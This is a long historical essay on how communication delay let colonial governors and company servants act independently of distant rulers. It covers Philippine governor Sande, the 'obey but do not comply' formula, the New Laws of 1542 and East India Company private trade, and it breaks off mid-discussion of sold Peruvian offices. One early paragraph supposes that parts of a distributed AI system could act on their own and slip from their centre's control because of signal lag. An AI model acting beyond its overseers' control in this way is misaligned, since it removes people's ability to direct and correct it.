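# Communication delay and the independence of distant governors, from historical empires to AI

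## How long did a distant governor wait for an answer?

Before the electric telegraph, rulers governed distant provinces by letter. An order from Madrid or London to another continent travelled only as fast as a ship, and so did any question the official sent back about what it meant. An exchange took weeks on short routes and years on the longest. In the meantime, officials on the spot had to decide whom to fight, whom to pay and which laws to enforce, often with no instruction that fitted the case. The delay helps to explain why viceroys and governors acted so freely, but they also commanded soldiers and had interests of their own, and the effects of these factors are hard to separate.

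Francisco de Sande, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, wrote to Philip II from Manila on 7 June 1576 to propose conquering China, which he thought four to six thousand men could do. *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803* (Blair and Robertson, 2004) includes a translation of the letter and of the remarks that the king or his council wrote in the margin of a clerk's summary. The 1577 answer on China was that it was "not fitting at the present time" to discuss the matter, and that Sande was to keep the friendship of the Chinese and strictly follow his instructions about new conquests.

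While Sande waited for an answer, he sent a second report in June 1577 that repeated much of the first. Between March and May 1578 he took a fleet to Borneo and claimed the whole island for Spain. A reply that left Madrid in 1577 probably had to wait in Mexico for the next spring's ship across the Pacific, in which case the order to keep to his instructions was still on its way while he was fighting. In a letter of 30 May 1579, reprinted in Levesque's *The History of Micronesia*, he offered the king a newly built 600-ton vessel for the voyage to China. By then the refusal may well have reached him, and he may have hoped for a different answer.

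The problem has come up again for artificial intelligence. A very large AI system might one day have parts on different continents or planets, and signals between them could travel no faster than light. If the system also thinks much faster than a person, a delay too short for a human to notice could be a long wait for it. If each part can perceive, decide and act where it is, the part that sets the goals would be in roughly the position of a king with distant governors, and delay alone might weaken its control. Empires left a long record of people trying to direct capable agents from far away, but that record concerns human beings with families, debts and ambitions, so it may not apply to AI.

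In this report, the *centre* is the ruler, council or company board that issues orders. A *governor* is any official who rules a distant territory for the centre, and a viceroy is a governor who stands in for the monarch. Economists call the person who delegates a task the *principal* and the person who carries it out the *agent*. The two may have different goals and usually have different information. One person can be both principal and agent. Sande was the king's agent and the principal of the captain he sent from Borneo in May 1578 to subdue the Sulu Islands.

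*Communication lag* is the time from sending a report to receiving the answer. Figures are for the round trip unless marked "one way", as most records of mail speed are. Laakso (2007), in *Across the Oceans*, a history of nineteenth-century business mail, points out that newspapers cared about getting news first, while merchants also needed to react to it, and so needed a service that worked well in both directions. A governor who wanted permission needed the same, because he had to send a request and wait for the answer.

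### The parts of a round trip

A round trip had more parts than the two voyages:

lag = writing + waiting for a ship + travel to the centre + deliberation + waiting for a ship + travel back

Governors wrote while they waited for a ship, because there was little point in finishing a report before one could take it. Sande took office on 25 August 1575, and his first official report is dated more than nine months later, at the start of June, when the season favoured a departure. He hoped that a second ship would follow in about a month, but his shipwrights had already worked on it for five months. No ship had left the year before, and he enclosed the papers of an inquiry into the reason. Atlantic sailings were more frequent, but still infrequent. In 1718, Philip V tried to improve the mail service by ordering mail ships to leave Spain for the Indies four times a year. On that schedule, a letter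 that just missed a ship would still have waited up to three months for the next.

Sande's own passage from Acapulco, on the Pacific coast of Mexico, to Manila took 141 days. For the Atlantic leg, History Is Now Magazine calculates that a ship making a steady five knots would cover the almost 5,700 nautical miles from Seville to Veracruz in about 48 days. That leaves out bad weather, stops for supplies and quarantine, so real crossings would usually have taken longer. Letters between Manila and Madrid also commonly changed hands in Mexico, and something could go wrong at each handover. Sande packed his supporting papers, including a Chinese map and a book about China's revenues, in a box addressed to the viceroy in Mexico for forwarding. A note in the margin of the summary in Madrid records that the box had not arrived. The king's advisers therefore considered the invasion of China without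 the evidence Sande had collected for it.

Deliberation could be quick or very slow. Sande's letter had well over a hundred clauses. A clerk reduced them to an abstract, and short decisions were written beside them in the margin. Blair and Robertson admire this as a business-like way to dispose of letters fast. But a review in The Herald of a biography of Philip II quotes a complaint from 1584 that the king spent so much time on petty details that he had none left for what mattered most. When one overworked person has to read every message, messages wait in a queue, which grows with the size of the empire even if ships sail as fast as before.

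The answer then had to travel back, and its meaning might be unclear. *Lines of Communication*, a University of Texas Libraries exhibition on official correspondence in New Spain (roughly, colonial Mexico), shows this problem in the reforms of the early 1770s. Local officials needed full instructions and the chance to send back questions and complaints, but they waited weeks or months for each letter, so a vague order meant a second round trip.

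In the meantime, the governor's provisional decision was in force. Sande had taken away the grants of native tribute that the treasury officials in Manila held, and he asked the king to settle their appeal. The king's answer, written in the margin, was that Sande must return the grants, but the governor's decision stood until that answer arrived.

### Recorded times

The surviving figures measure different things, which is hard to see in a table without knowing their sources. The Roman figures come from single events that someone had a reason to record. *Herod Antipas, Tetrarch of Galilee and Peraea* mentions that Alexandria knew of the emperor Galba's death, in AD 69, within 27 days. Another figure comes from the case of Petronius, governor of Syria under Caligula, who put off carrying out an order and wrote a careful explanation. According to the *Legatio Ad Gaium* of Philo of Alexandria,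 he sent it with messengers who were used to fast journeys, and Caligula was in a rage before he had finished reading it. Josephus, in *The Wars of the Jews*, reports that Caligula wrote back threatening Petronius with death, and that a storm kept the messengers at sea for three months. Other messengers, carrying news of Caligula's death, had a good voyage and reached Petronius 27 days before the letter did.

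For Spanish America there are individual letters and announcements. MEPSI, a society of collectors of Mexican stamps and postal history, exhibits a letter from Rome that went through Cádiz and reached Mexico City in May 1669, after nine months. El Palacio's *223 Years of Colonial Mail in New Mexico* describes a royal marriage of May 1785 that the governor of New Mexico proclaimed sixteen months later. A royal marriage was not urgent news, so that figure belongs at the slow end. For Manila in the seventeenth century, *Manila and their agents in the court* gives three to five years for a full round trip, from sending information to receiving instructions. The delay was bad enough that the Philippine authorities sent deputies, called *procuradores*, to press their business at court in person.

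Thomas Paine complained in 1776 that Britain's American colonies waited four or five months for an answer and then needed five or six more to explain it. Bunk's *We Learned of The Queen’s Death Instantly* quotes the passage in its account of how the colonies heard of a royal death in 1760. Paine was arguing for independence and had reason to exaggerate the wait, but four or five months fits a crossing of about six weeks each way plus some time in London.

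| Route | Date | Time | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome to Alexandria | AD 69 | 27 days, one way | News of an emperor's death | *Herod Antipas, Tetrarch of Galilee and Peraea* |
| Rome to Syria | AD 41 | about 3 months, one way | One letter, held up by a storm | Josephus |
| Seville to Veracruz | Age of sail | about 48 days, one way | Calculated; no stops or bad weather | History Is Now Magazine |
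| Rome to Mexico City, via Cádiz | 1668–69 | 9 months, one way | One letter | MEPSI |
| Spain to New Mexico | 1785–86 | 16 months, one way | Event to local proclamation | El Palacio |
| Manila to Madrid and back | 17th century | 3 to 5 years, round trip | General range | *Manila and their agents in the court* |
| London to New York | 1760–61 | 77 days, one way | King's death to arrival of the official letter | Bunk |
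| American colonies to London and back | 1776 | 4 to 5 months, round trip | Paine's estimate | Bunk |
| Bombay to London | 1820 | 121 days, one way | Shortest lag | Laakso |
| Bombay to London | 1860 | 25 days, one way | Shortest lag | Laakso |
| Calcutta to London | 1820 | 128 days, one way | Shortest lag | Laakso |
| Calcutta to London | 1860 | 35 days, one way | Shortest lag | Laakso |

The figures for India are the most systematic. Laakso takes them from *Shrinking the world* (Kaukiainen 2001), which counts the days between a ship's arrival in a foreign port and the report of that arrival in *Lloyd's List*, a London shipping paper. Doubling these dispatch times gives a rough best case for a question and its answer, assuming London replied on the day the letter came and a ship was waiting. Between Calcutta and London, this was 256 days in 1820 and 70 days in 1860. Kaukiainen finds that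 dispatch times across the world fell on average to about a third over those forty years. Much of the fall was due to steamers and to railways across the isthmuses of Suez and Panama, and all of it came before long-distance telegraph lines were in use.

### Why an average misleads

A governor could not plan by the average delay. Petronius's two messages crossed the same sea, but one took months longer than it should have. Much of the variation was seasonal. Sande opened his report by describing the winds around the Philippines. The *brisas*, from November to the end of May, helped ships coming from Mexico, while the *vendavales*, which set in around the end of May or the middle of June, blew against them. He had sailed in April, lost time in calms, and met the contrary wind near the end of the voyage. With one or two sailings a year, a letter that reached the harbour a week after the ship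 had gone might arrive a year late.

A shipwreck made the wait even longer. As Sande was finishing his letter, he heard that the year's ship from Mexico had been lost, and he asked the king for new copies of every paper on board. Madrid agreed to send them. Anything the king had sent to Manila on that ship would therefore reach the governor only after another full round trip, with his request going to Spain and the copies coming back. In wartime, enemy cruisers captured some ships, adding to the losses from weather. Correspondents sent duplicates by different ships as a precaution, and the letter that reached Mexico City in 1669 carries the words "2ª Via", which mark it as one of these copies. *L’empire du soleil couchant* (2025), a history of communication between Manila, Mexico City and Madrid from 1565 to 1609, concludes that the arrangements were a collection of people and routes under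 constant uncertainty rather than a system.

The uncertainty mattered as well as the length of the wait, because a governor who heard nothing had to guess why and could guess in his own favour. In July 1581 Sande's successor, Gonzalo Ronquillo de Peñalosa, asked the king, among other things, whether Manila was to be his capital. Someone at court wrote on the letter, "Seen; an answer is unnecessary." Nobody in Manila could have known whether the court had chosen not to answer, a ship had been lost, the council was slow or a reply was due next summer.

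### The death of George II

The news of George II's death shows where delays occurred. The king died on 25 October 1760, during the Seven Years' War, when North America was one of the main theatres. Judges, sheriffs and jailers acted in his name, so in legal theory their authority lapsed at his death until the new king, George III, renewed it. Britain had already addressed this problem with a rule that kept Parliament in session and officials in their posts for six months after a monarch's death.

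As Bunk recounts, the Board of Trade, which administered the colonies, needed eight days to prepare a basic circular letter to them. The Board gave no instructions in it about continuing the government, but promised to send them later. Bad weather then held the ships at Falmouth until 13 November. The New York packet took 43 days to reach land at Martha's Vineyard and another 15 to reach New York, on 10 January 1761. The governing council there proclaimed George III on 17 January, 84 days after George II's death. The ocean crossing accounted for only about half of that time. New Jersey had to wait until 26 January, because the governor of New York had mistakenly sent its copy to Philadelphia and the Pennsylvanians returned it by ordinary post.

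Unofficial news of the king's death arrived sooner. A captain about six weeks out from London brought it to Boston, where a newspaper printed it on 29 December. But the report did not settle whether judges still held office. Pennsylvanians asked whether rulings by judges the late king had commissioned were valid. The New York legislature refused the governor's call to convene, arguing that it might no longer exist. Massachusetts had copied the English six-month rule, but it was unclear when the six months had begun.

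The law did not justify all of this doubt. In 1760 the Gazette, the government's official newspaper, cited an act from Queen Anne's time under which no civil or military office in the "Plantations", meaning the colonies, would become void until six months after a monarch's death. Bunk's picture of colonies with inconsistent rules, or none, therefore needs some correction for office-holders. The clause covers offices, places and employments, however, and an elected assembly hardly fits any of those words, so the New York legislators had the better argument. At least four colonies (New York, New Jersey, South Carolina and Bermuda) took up bills to set the period at six months and to start it when the colony proclaimed the death, rather than when the monarch actually died.

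### The ratio of lag to local change

The colonists' difficulty was not that 84 days is a long time in itself. A question about a land survey could have waited. What mattered was how the wait compared with the time in which things on the spot would change:

*R* = *L* / *T*

Let *R* = *L*/*T*, where *L* is the communication lag and *T* is the time it takes for the local situation to change so much that an answer to the old report no longer fits. If *R* is well below 1, the centre can direct the governor because its answer arrives while the question is still open. If *R* is above 1, the answer arrives after the situation has changed, and the governor has in effect made the decision, whether he wanted to or not.

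On the day of the proclamation, New York had 98 days left until 25 April 1761, when six months from the king's actual death would run out. Paine reckoned that an answer from London took four or five months, so *R* was between about one and a quarter and one and a half. A colony that asked London which day the six months ran from could therefore expect the reply after the earlier of the two possible end dates had passed.

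*T* depends more on the matter being decided than on the place, so one governor could face very different ratios at once. In September 1574 a Chinese pirate, Limahon, attacked Manila, then attacked again a few days later. A round trip took at least three years, so *R* for the defence of the city was in the hundreds, and the king could have had no part in it. The campaign against the pirate's fort set out the following March, about six months after the first attack, so its *R* was still about six. Sande proposed invading China in 1576 and was still proposing it in 1579, and little had changed in between. For that question *R* was near 1 or below it, so an order from Madrid not to attack was worth sending even if it took two years to arrive.

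Faster mail could lower *R* without any change in the governor. For example, for a quarrel with a neighbouring ruler that will reach a crisis in three months, *R* falls from about 2.8 in 1820 to about 0.8 in 1860, based on the best-case times between Calcutta and London. An official in 1820 had to settle the quarrel himself, but by 1860 he could, with luck, have asked London first.

A clerk in the capital could work out *L* from the dates on letters. *T* was harder to know, because the centre learned how fast events were moving in a province mostly from the governor's own reports, and a governor who wanted to decide matters himself had good reason to describe them as urgent.

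## How could a viceroy refuse an order without rebelling?

A Spanish official who thought a royal order would do harm could accept it without carrying it out. The formula for this was *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but I do not comply". Obeying an order meant acknowledging the king's right to give it, while complying meant putting it into effect. An official who obeyed but postponed compliance remained legally loyal while waiting for the king to reconsider.

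### Where the formula came from

The formula is older than Spain's overseas empire, so long ocean voyages cannot have produced it. *La fórmula "Obedézcase pero no se cumpla" en el Derecho castellano* (1980) studies its use in late medieval Castilian law. Castilians called a royal letter that went against established law a *carta desaforada*, and they needed a way to resist one without denying the king's authority. John Leddy Phelan's *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (2018), first published in English in 1960, traces the formula to a principle of Roman law that the prince cannot will an injustice. If an order would cause one, the king must have lacked some information, and a good servant would supply it before doing anything the king would regret.

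The neighbouring kingdom of Navarre, which had the same king, went further. In 1556 its parliament complained that officials had carried out some royal decrees without the countersignature of Navarre's own council. The crown at first evaded the complaint by citing the king's absence from Spain, but after two more protests it agreed that no decree should take effect there without the countersignature. A courier from the Castilian court could reach Navarre in days. People there wanted a check on royal orders to protect their own laws, even when the orders were based on recent news.

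In the Americas and the Philippines, distance made the old device much more useful. Phelan describes a procedure that the law allowed to the chief magistrates there:

1. The official received the order with respect and declared that he obeyed it.
2. He suspended it, on the ground that carrying it out would cause an injustice or dangerous unrest.
3. He wrote at once to the Council of the Indies, which ran the empire under the king, to justify himself.
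4. The Council issued the order again unchanged, or altered it to meet his objections.

If the order came back unchanged, the official could use the formula again and hope the matter would get lost in the Council's paperwork. But if he misjudged how much the Council cared about the order, he risked a reprimand, dismissal or prison, and Phelan notes that many careers ended this way.

Each pass through these steps took one communication lag. From Manila, two passes could take up to a decade. Suspension could postpone the crisis but did not shorten the wait. In the ratio *R* = *L*/*T*, the official tried to lengthen *T* without changing *L*, so that the question would still be open when the answer came.

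The premise about the king's ignorance was often true, but Phelan adds that delay was only part of the reason. The Council wanted uniform practice across the empire and often sent one decree to every *audiencia* (a high court that also advised the viceroy or governor), sometimes treating the Philippines as if they were another Mexico. Faster ships would not have solved this problem. The premise was also convenient for officials, because if a just king could order harm only by mistake, they could treat any order they disliked as a mistake, even one the king had given knowing the harm it would do.

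### The New Laws in Mexico

The New Laws of 1542 tested the formula on the most valuable property in Spanish America, the *encomienda*. This grant entitled a Spaniard, the *encomendero*, to the tribute of certain native communities and, in practice, often to their labour. The laws banned the enslavement of native people and all new grants of encomiendas. When an encomendero died, his communities were to pass to the crown rather than his heirs. Viceroys, governors, treasury officials, bishops and monasteries were to lose their encomiendas immediately, and an official could not keep his by offering to resign.

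In *Leyes y ordenanzas nuevamente hechas por S. M. para la gobernación*, which Universitat de València reproduces in full, the king concedes that he often cannot judge requests from the Indies for lack of information. He tells petitioners to go first to their audiencia, which is to send him a sealed report with its opinion. To prevent delay, he orders the audiencias to cut back oversized encomiendas despite any appeal or *suplicación*, the petition by which a subject asked the king to reconsider. He also had the laws printed and sent to friars for translation into native languages, so that the people the laws protected would know of them. A governor would find it harder to suppress a law after friars had read it out in the villages.

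Two officials left Sanlúcar, in southern Spain, on 3 November 1543 to put the laws into effect. Francisco Tello de Sandoval, a royal inspector, went to Mexico, and Blasco Núñez Vela went to Peru as its first viceroy. They make an unusually good comparison because they carried the same laws and sailed on the same day.

In Mexico the most contested clauses of the New Laws did not come into force, but accounts differ on who held them back. According to the encyclopedia entry *New Laws of 1542*, the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, refrained from enforcing them to avoid a rebellion. The formula was already old, so versions in which he introduced it for the occasion cannot be right. In *Ordenanzas del visitador de la Nueva España, Tello de Sandoval*, a study of the inspector's own legislation, Sánchez Bella writes that it was Tello who published the laws, suspended the most radical chapters and meanwhile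 informed the Council.

The notary Antonio de Turcios recorded the laws' arrival. Tello presented them on 13 March 1544 to Mendoza and the judges of the audiencia. These officials "obeyed" the laws with all reverence and, instead of withholding compliance, ordered people to keep and comply with them. On 24 March a crier read out the laws in full in the main square, with Mendoza and Tello present. In May Tello had a copy of this record made to send to the king.

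Turcios certified two ceremonies, and anyone who wanted to suspend a clause could have done so afterwards by a separate act or by not enforcing it. His record therefore doesn't rule out a suspension, but it contradicts the picture of a viceroy who said "I do not comply" when the laws were put before him.

Tello is more likely than Mendoza to have ordered the suspension. He had come with full powers and specific orders to see to the laws, while Mendoza was in no position to defy them alone because Tello was also investigating him. *Fragmento de la visita hecha a don Antonio de Mendoza* preserves the questions that Mendoza wanted put to witnesses in answer to the inspector's charges. The two were on such bad terms that in 1548 the Council told Tello to take no part in deciding the case against the viceroy. Some doubt remains, because Sánchez Bella cites earlier historians for the suspension,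 not a decree. Mendoza must at least have gone along with it, since he ran the government from day to day, and this may be why he got the credit.

The suspension was also partial. In 1545 Tello's envoy Diego Ramírez was still proclaiming the New Laws in the provinces. That year, at the urging of Tello and many others, the emperor Charles V revoked the chapter that would have ended the encomiendas and another that barred lawsuits over them. In 1546 he told Mendoza to redistribute native communities. Neither official suffered for the suspension. Charles later made Mendoza viceroy of Peru, and Tello became president of the Council of the Indies in 1565.

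### The New Laws in Peru

Núñez Vela landed in northern Peru on 14 March 1544, a day after Tello presented the laws in Mexico City. He began taking measures on his way south, and news of them reached Lima before he did. By the time he arrived in mid-May, officials and clergy were hostile. He seems to have had doubts by then too, because he agreed to join the landowners in asking the emperor to suspend the laws. But he refused to suspend them himself while they waited for the reply, saying he had no authority to do so.

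If Phelan is right about the general rule, a viceroy had some power to delay a harmful order. Núñez Vela may have thought that his instructions to punish offenders severely took that power away. As a result, he sent a request to Spain and let the crisis continue. His journey from Sanlúcar to Lima had taken about six and a half months. At that pace, a question and its answer would take thirteen months. The audiencia deposed him after four, so *R* was about 3. Even a courier who travelled twice as fast would have returned too late.

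Much of what happened in those four months had little to do with the mail. Núñez Vela imprisoned the previous governor. On the night of 13 September, in his palace, he accused the royal official Juan Suárez de Carbajal of treason and stabbed him to death in the quarrel that followed. Five days later the judges removed the viceroy from office and put him on a ship for Spain. The judge guarding him freed him, and he landed in the north and raised troops. Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of the conqueror Francisco Pizarro, entered Lima on 28 October with 1,200 soldiers. On 18 January 1546 Pizarro's army defeated Núñez Vela's smaller force at Añaquito, near Quito, killed him and cut off his head.

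By the time Núñez Vela died, the emperor had already revoked the chapter on encomiendas. Word of the repeal might not have stopped the war, which had its own momentum by then. Because the repeal came first, the crown cannot have given way in response to the viceroy's death, as the common story claims. Reports of his overthrow in September 1544 could, however, have reached the court in time to influence the decision.

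Mexico and Peru differed in more than the suspension of the New Laws. Mendoza had governed Mexico since 1535, whereas Núñez Vela and his audiencia were new to Peru and soon at odds. Peru had just been through a civil war between the followers of Pizarro and those of his rival Diego de Almagro, which left it full of armed veterans. One clause of the New Laws took encomiendas from the leading men whom the authorities found guilty in that conflict. These men stood to lose their encomiendas at once, while an ordinary encomendero in Mexico could expect to keep his until he died. A more patient viceroy might have avoided another war, but his task would have been harder than Tello's.

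Pizarro at first presented himself as loyal to the king. He marched under the royal banner, and the audiencia swore him in as interim governor until the king named someone else. Gloël and Morong Reyes, in *Resistance as a service to restore good government in the kingdoms*, find the same attitude in several kingdoms of the Spanish monarchy. They argue that subjects took up arms to show the king that his officials were governing badly and that he needed to intervene. They describe this as an extension of "obey but do not comply" and distinguish it from rebellion, which was illegitimate by definition. The leader of an army could evidently make the same claim as an official who refused an order in writing, and nobody could easily disprove it as long as the king was silent.

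The king responded by sending Pedro de la Gasca, a priest and diplomat. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, he brought no army but had full powers to govern and to negotiate a settlement, and he provisionally suspended the New Laws. The crown had lost Peru under a viceroy who believed he could not suspend a law without asking, so it gave La Gasca more freedom to decide, although he would be just as far away. This made sense because narrower instructions would have relied on news many months old, and La Gasca could offer terms that the other side could accept at once.

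La Gasca's arrival also tested Pizarro's professed loyalty. An interim governor should have handed power to the king's representative, but Pizarro chose to fight. According to the encyclopedia, he declared Peru independent, which seems inconsistent with the oath he took in 1544, though he may have changed his position. Many of his supporters accepted La Gasca's pardon. In April 1548 most of his army deserted him at Jaquijahuana, near Cuzco, and La Gasca had him executed.

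### Correction or cover?

Historians can read the practice of suspension in two ways. It may have let the centre correct orders based on old or incomplete news. Phelan is close to this view. He argues that new instructions from Spain usually reflected the opinion of officials in the Indies to some extent, so the result was a workable compromise between what the Council wanted and what local pressures allowed. Or suspension may have given people who wanted to keep their tribute and workers a respectable excuse for not obeying. The abstract of *Visions of Royal Authority in the Early Modern Spanish Empire*, a 2026 AHA panel, is closer to this second view, since it emphasizes local agents who interpreted royal authority to suit their own agendas.

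An official's letter justifying his refusal is weak evidence of good faith, because an honest man and a dishonest one would both plead local conditions. A better test is whether the letter contained anything the king had not known when he gave the order. In April 1521 the regent in Spain signed orders for an inspector, Cristóbal de Tapia, to investigate Hernán Cortés in Mexico. By the time Tapia presented his papers on 24 December, Cortés had taken the Aztec capital, so the order was out of date. But Cortés's men also had strong reasons of their own to keep an investigator away. They claimed that Tapia's commission rested on misrepresentations to the government and found a technical fault in it, and within a week he had agreed to leave.

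Tello had less news to report from Mexico in 1544. Sánchez Bella notes that the court had feared strong hostility from the colonists before Tello sailed. The emperor knew that encomenderos would object to losing their encomiendas, and had decided to go ahead anyway. Tello could tell him how strong the opposition was and how far the economy depended on the grants. That might justify a change of mind, but the formula was meant for a slightly different case, in which the king was unaware of a fact.

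A refusal is stronger evidence of independence when it continues after the king has heard the objection. Phelan's main example concerns forced labour in Mexico. An epidemic in 1576–79 had killed a large part of the native population, but the Spanish towns still expected to be fed. In November 1601 the crown ordered a drastic cut in the work that native people had to do. The viceroys and the audiencia accepted that the workers needed relief, but did not comply because they thought the order would turn a threat of hunger in the towns into famine. Nor did they comply when the crown issued another order to the same end in May 1609. Seven and a half years had passed, enough time for the objections to cross the Atlantic and be answered several times. The officials may still have been right about the famine, but by 1609 they could hardly suppose that the king had not heard of the danger, so they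 were setting their judgment against his.

Witnesses with different interests help too. The Council received letters directly from judges, treasury officials and bishops as well as from the viceroy. A viceroy's account deserved more belief if his enemies confirmed it. Tello and Mendoza disagreed on much else but both let the Mexican suspension stand, which counts in its favour. But enemies can share an interest. *La conciencia y la voluntad* (1997) describes the crown sending Tello to inspect Mendoza at the request of Cortés, under pressure from the old conquerors, whom the laws threatened. The clergy also had a stake in labour, since Phelan lists their building projects among the demands on native workers. The native communities would have been better witnesses, because they had to live with the delay.

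That harm was avoidable, as the New Laws' rules for large lawsuits show. The loser of a case worth 10,000 gold pesos or more could appeal to the king. The audiencia's judgment usually took effect in the meantime, but the winner had to give security that he would repay everything if the king reversed it. When an official suspended a law on encomiendas, the encomendero went on collecting tribute and gave no security. An official who only wanted time for the king to reconsider could have asked for a similar safeguard, such as having the disputed tribute held until the king answered. Such a request would be good evidence of his intentions.

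A single case will often not show whether suspending an order corrected a mistake or protected local interests, so a count of many cases would be more informative. If suspension mainly corrected mistakes, officials should have held back bad orders of every kind, including some that favoured the colonists at the expense of native people. If it mainly protected local interests, nearly all the suspended orders should be ones that would have cost the colonists money.

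Polo de Ondegardo, a jurist in Peru, recalled some years later the great noise that the New Laws had made, and remarked that everything good in them had gradually been carried out with time, without anyone noticing. Sánchez Bella quotes him with approval but credits the governors' policy and steady pressure from the clergy. To that extent, the suspension in Mexico did allow time for reform. But the colonists won the central dispute, over the encomienda. According to the introduction to Fordham University's *The Laws and ordinances newly made by His Majesty for the government*, the crown had wanted to limit the encomenderos' power as well as to protect native people, and it eventually allowed the system to continue.

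## How did officials use distance to enrich themselves?

By suspending the New Laws, officials in Mexico let colonists keep income that the crown had meant to take away. Other officials used distance to make money for themselves, usually without having to refuse an order. Income seems to have been a much more common aim than power, though nobody has counted the motives of distant officials across several empires. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, describe private trade by employees as pervasive in all the European companies operating in Asia. In Spanish America, men paid the crown large sums to govern a province for five years. Guardado (2018), in *Corruption and the Value of Public Office*, notes that such a post did little for the holder's career but promised a quick fortune.

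### Why theft was hard to detect

A distant official usually kept the accounts by which his superiors judged him. The English East India Company relied on *factors*, merchants who bought goods in Asia and stored them in warehouses until a ship came. When a factor sent home a poor cargo at a high price, the cause might be a bad harvest, bad judgement or theft. The directors in London were six to eight months away and learned about Asian prices mainly from their own employees. The factors' reports were carried home by ships' officers, and the two groups had spent months together, long enough to agree on a story.

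Written records were not much more reliable. The most common crew size in the Company's shipping records is 99, because the Company would have paid extra fees for a crew of more than 100. If the Company adjusted its own figures to save money, its servants could do the same.

An official who cared only about money would cheat when

*kG* > *pF*

where *G* is what he could make, *k* is the share of it he could get home safely, *p* is the chance that his superiors would punish him, and *F* is what he would lose if they did. Delay mainly lowers *p*. Suppose that a colleague in India accused a factor, and the directors wanted to hear his side before they acted. The accusation, the request for an explanation, the reply and the final order would each take six to eight months, or 24 to 32 months in all, even if a ship was always waiting. By then the factor might have left, or died. Erikson and Bearman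 cite mortality of 15 to 20% per sailing season in the Company's service, which comes to about 28 to 36% over two seasons. A man who faced those odds had reason to get rich quickly and to worry little about a distant penalty.

Erikson told Columbia Magazine that misconduct was sometimes noticed and punished, so the chance of punishment was still above zero. The other quantities in the formula could change a great deal while the mail stayed as slow as before, so their effects can be separated from that of delay.

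### The English captains

By 1680 the English Company had given up the *country trade*, or trade between Asian ports. It hired ships and told their captains to load goods at a factor's warehouse and come home. A ship was supposed to spend about six months in Asia. But the Company also let officers and seamen carry their own goods in the hold between Asian ports, partly to make up for poor pay. A captain who missed the season for the voyage home could therefore trade for another year in a ship the Company was paying for.

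Captains did not record private trade in their logs, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from ships' routes, using the records of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They ignored simple trips back and forth between two ports, because local merchants sometimes hired the Company's ships for these. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, they classified 288 (about 27%) as private trade.

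The method will have caught some innocent captains and missed some guilty ones. As a check, Erikson and Bearman looked at how well each captain knew the regions on his route, since a man trading for himself needed to know the local officials, customs duties and bribes. Captains with experience of four or more regions traded privately on 27 of their 41 voyages by this measure, compared with 66 of 367 for captains with experience of only one. This supports the classification, although part of the pattern may arise because a ship that wandered through many regions was more likely to reach some that its captain already knew. Captains with no experience had a higher rate (79 of 303) than those with a little. Some of them had probably missed the season by mistake.

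The directors did not want this. Their letters urged "quick despatch" and complained of ships that had missed the season for rounding the Cape of Good Hope. Late ships disrupted sales in London, and the Company had to pay their owners for the extra time. These charges may have reached 36% of the profits in a sailing season. Yet the directors could not easily replace a captain, because the shipowners had the right to sell the captaincy, which was traded like other property. The directors would have faced this obstacle even if India had been a week away, because it was contractual.

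The Company got control of its captains in the later eighteenth century. It had far more resources after its conquests in Bengal, and in the 1780s it reformed the sale of captaincies. Private trade also became less profitable as other merchants broke into the Company's monopoly. None of this depended on faster letters, since mail times in Kaukiainen's data fell sharply only after 1820. But the conquests gave the Company a government in India that could watch captains from much closer than London, so a captain's distance from his nearest supervisor may have mattered more than his distance from the directors.

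### Why Dutch control weakened

The Dutch East India Company had tried much earlier to supervise its employees from nearby. It barred individuals from the country trade to protect its own profits, and it ran its Asian business from a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. A supervisor there could hear of a theft in Java or Sumatra long before the directors in the Netherlands did. But he was also far from the directors himself and had accounts of his own. Erikson and Bearman, drawing on the sociologist Julia Adams, describe Batavia as a centre of consumption and corruption. Its authorities lived off existing revenues and neglected new markets, most notably direct trade with China.

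Adams's 1996 article, *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men*, is about why the Dutch Company's control decayed. According to Erikson and Bearman, she found that the controls broke down because the English Company gave employees in Asia more ways to send money home.

This mattered because a fortune made illegally in Asia was of limited use if its owner could not take it home to Europe. Silver was heavy, and a Dutch servant who shipped it on his employer's vessels risked discovery. He could instead pay it into the Company's treasury in Asia and collect the sum in the Netherlands with a bill of exchange, a written order to pay. But then his employer would see how much he had, and might wonder how he had earned it on his salary. An English merchant could take the silver and arrange payment in Europe without the Dutch Company knowing. In the formula, this raised *k*. It may also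 have lowered *F*, because a man whom the Dutch dismissed could still do business with the English.

The Dutch Company's control over its servants weakened, though there is little sign that the wait for letters grew longer. In the eighteenth century the return fleet from Batavia took about eight months on average, much the same as the longer English passages. English voyages became shorter over time, which Erikson and Bearman attribute less to better ships than to the English Company's firmer control of its routes. Something other than delay must therefore explain the weakening of Dutch control, and the English outlets for money are a good candidate.

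Delay may still have been necessary, since a clerk in Amsterdam whose employer could inspect his books every week would have gained little from an English merchant's help. Besides the English outlets for money, Adams blamed the Dutch network itself, in which information passed through Batavia and the people there knew more than the directors. Comparing Dutch posts near English settlements, such as those in Bengal, with posts that the English rarely visited could separate the two explanations. Discipline should have failed first in Bengal if the outlets were decisive, but at about the same time everywhere if the main trouble was Batavia's control of information.

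The Dutch eventually relaxed their rules too. *In the shadow of the company* (Nierstrasz, 2008), a history of the Dutch Company and its servants from 1740 to 1796, describes a "new dual system" in which servants traded for themselves alongside the Company's monopolies. The contrast between permissive English and strict Dutch therefore fits the earlier period better. Company policy also affected which methods of control worked. *Agents with Principles*, a study of more than half a million Dutch Company seafarers between 1700 and 1796, finds that monitoring reduced desertion when the Company kept private trade subordinate to its chain of command, but that social bonds among the men worked better when it put private trade first.

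### The price of a province in Peru

The Spanish crown took a share of officials' profits in advance by selling them their posts. It had long sold minor offices, such as those of notaries. From 1670 Charles II, who needed money for his wars, also sold offices whose holders governed people, judged them and collected their taxes. Guardado (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on these sales, counts more than 2,600 posts sold by 1751. Most were provincial governorships, whose holders were called *corregidores* in Peru.

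The average price of a provincial post was about 4,000 pesos, which a native labourer would have needed 44 years to earn. Historians estimate that the holder could make between 60,000 and 150,000 pesos, or 15 to 37 times the average price. If buyers expected to make that much, it is odd that they did not bid prices much higher. Perhaps the estimates describe the richer provinces, while the average price includes poor ones. Buyers may also have allowed for the risk of dying before they made their money, or there may have been too few of them to compete hard.

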